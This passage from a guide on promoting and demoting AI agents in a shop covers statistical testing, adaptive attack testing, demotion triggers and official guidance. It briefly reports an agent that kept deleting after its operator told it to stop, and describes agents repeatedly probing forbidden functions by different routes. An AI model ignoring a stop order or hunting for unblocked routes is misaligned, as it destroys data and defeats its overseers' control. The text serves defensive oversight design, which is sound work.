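The calculation assumes that the trials resemble future work, which is often its weakest assumption. If a certain kind of complaint arrives once in 1,000 requests, a trial of 300 has a 74% chance of including none. The agent could get every such complaint wrong and still have a perfect record in the trial. Yue's agent had a similar problem, because the test inbox never became large enough to reveal the failure.

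Attacks are harder to test for because they don't arrive at random. An attacker looks for the one message that works and then sends it as often as possible. Handling 3,000 ordinary complaints correctly is little evidence that an agent would resist that message. Passing a fixed set of attacks isn't enough either, as the adaptive attacks by Kurakin and colleagues showed.

If the shop runs ten complaints 30 times each, it learns a lot about those ten but little about other complaints. It should write separate tests for rare conditions, such as an order in two currencies, an empty database response or a mailbox ten times the usual size, and report those results on their own, because an average over all the tests would hide them.

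To test the agent's resistance to attacks, the shop can ask testers to adapt their messages to the agent's responses. This can find problems but can't rule them out, because other testers, or the same ones with more time, might succeed where these failed. The caps and credentials therefore have to stay in place after promotion, even for an agent with an excellent record.

### Moving an agent down

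Before the agent starts work, an operator should decide what triggers a demotion, because nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running yet. The table gives triggers for the shop.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for restoring access |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden action succeeds | Revoke the credential that allowed it | Someone closes the route and repeats all the limit tests |
| The tools or permissions differ from the approved record | Remove the addition, or suspend the agent | Someone rates the addition and approves it |
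| The model, harness or a critical control changes | Return the affected actions to shadow operation | The agent passes new limit tests and trials |
| Clerks approve planted mistakes | Remove the action that depends on their approval | New planted mistakes show that review works, or a firm limit replaces it |
| A recovery test fails | Withdraw that write from any agent at stage 4 | The agent can restore the earlier state again |
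| Errors exceed the agreed rate | Lower the cap or return to drafts | Someone finds the cause and the agent passes a new trial |
| The harness repeatedly blocks forbidden attempts | Pause the agent and read the logs | Someone can explain the attempts |

One blocked attempt to use a forbidden function needn't lead to a demotion, since it shows that the limit works. The agent may have tried the function because its description was unclear. Repeated attempts by different routes are more worrying, because one of those routes may not be blocked.

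The threshold for errors has to allow for chance. If the shop demotes the agent at five wrong refunds in a day, an agent with the expected 0.5% error rate will trigger a false alarm about every seven weeks. If the error rate rises to 2%, the agent will reach the threshold on the first day about 70% of the time. This works only if someone checks enough refunds to notice the mistakes quickly.

Demotion shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Yue's agent kept deleting after she told it to stop. The harness or the outside service should withdraw the credential, and staff should be able to trigger this from a phone. The joint guidance also recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. It is reasonable to let any clerk demote the agent but require its owner to approve a promotion, because a mistaken demotion usually wastes only some time.

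Removing an agent's access mid-task can leave the task half finished. If the agent has reserved a replacement kettle but not created the shipping order, it may no longer be able to release the reservation, so the harness needs permission to undo the logged steps. The shop should practise a demotion during a quiet hour to find out whether this works and how long it takes.

### What official guidance asks for

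Official guidance supports most of this approach, though it leaves the numbers to the operator. The May 2026 version of IMDA's framework says that how much harm an agent can do depends partly on whether it can write or only read, and on whether its changes can be reversed. The framework asks organisations to consider human approval for irreversible actions such as permanent deletions, messages and payments. It recommends access controls over instructions in a prompt. Its advice on OpenClaw includes attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work.

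The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May on behalf of six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice might rule out even a stage 3 agent that reads customers' addresses. But they also explain how to control high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further.

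The agencies suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, and they would deny agents write access to logs. They say a person should approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, opening outgoing network connections and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also recommend increasing access in phases, reducing it after failures, and prioritizing reversibility over efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

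NIST's 2025 taxonomy grades read and write permissions but doesn't cover when an organisation should move an agent from one to another. Hsu and colleagues describe a more specific reference model for financial firms, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore published in July 2026. In this model, software checks an agent's identity, delegated authority and risk limits before each action. They also note that US federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk.

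The joint guidance recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access, but it doesn't specify an error rate or a number of trials. The shop has to set both for each action, based on how much harm a mistake would do and who would bear it.
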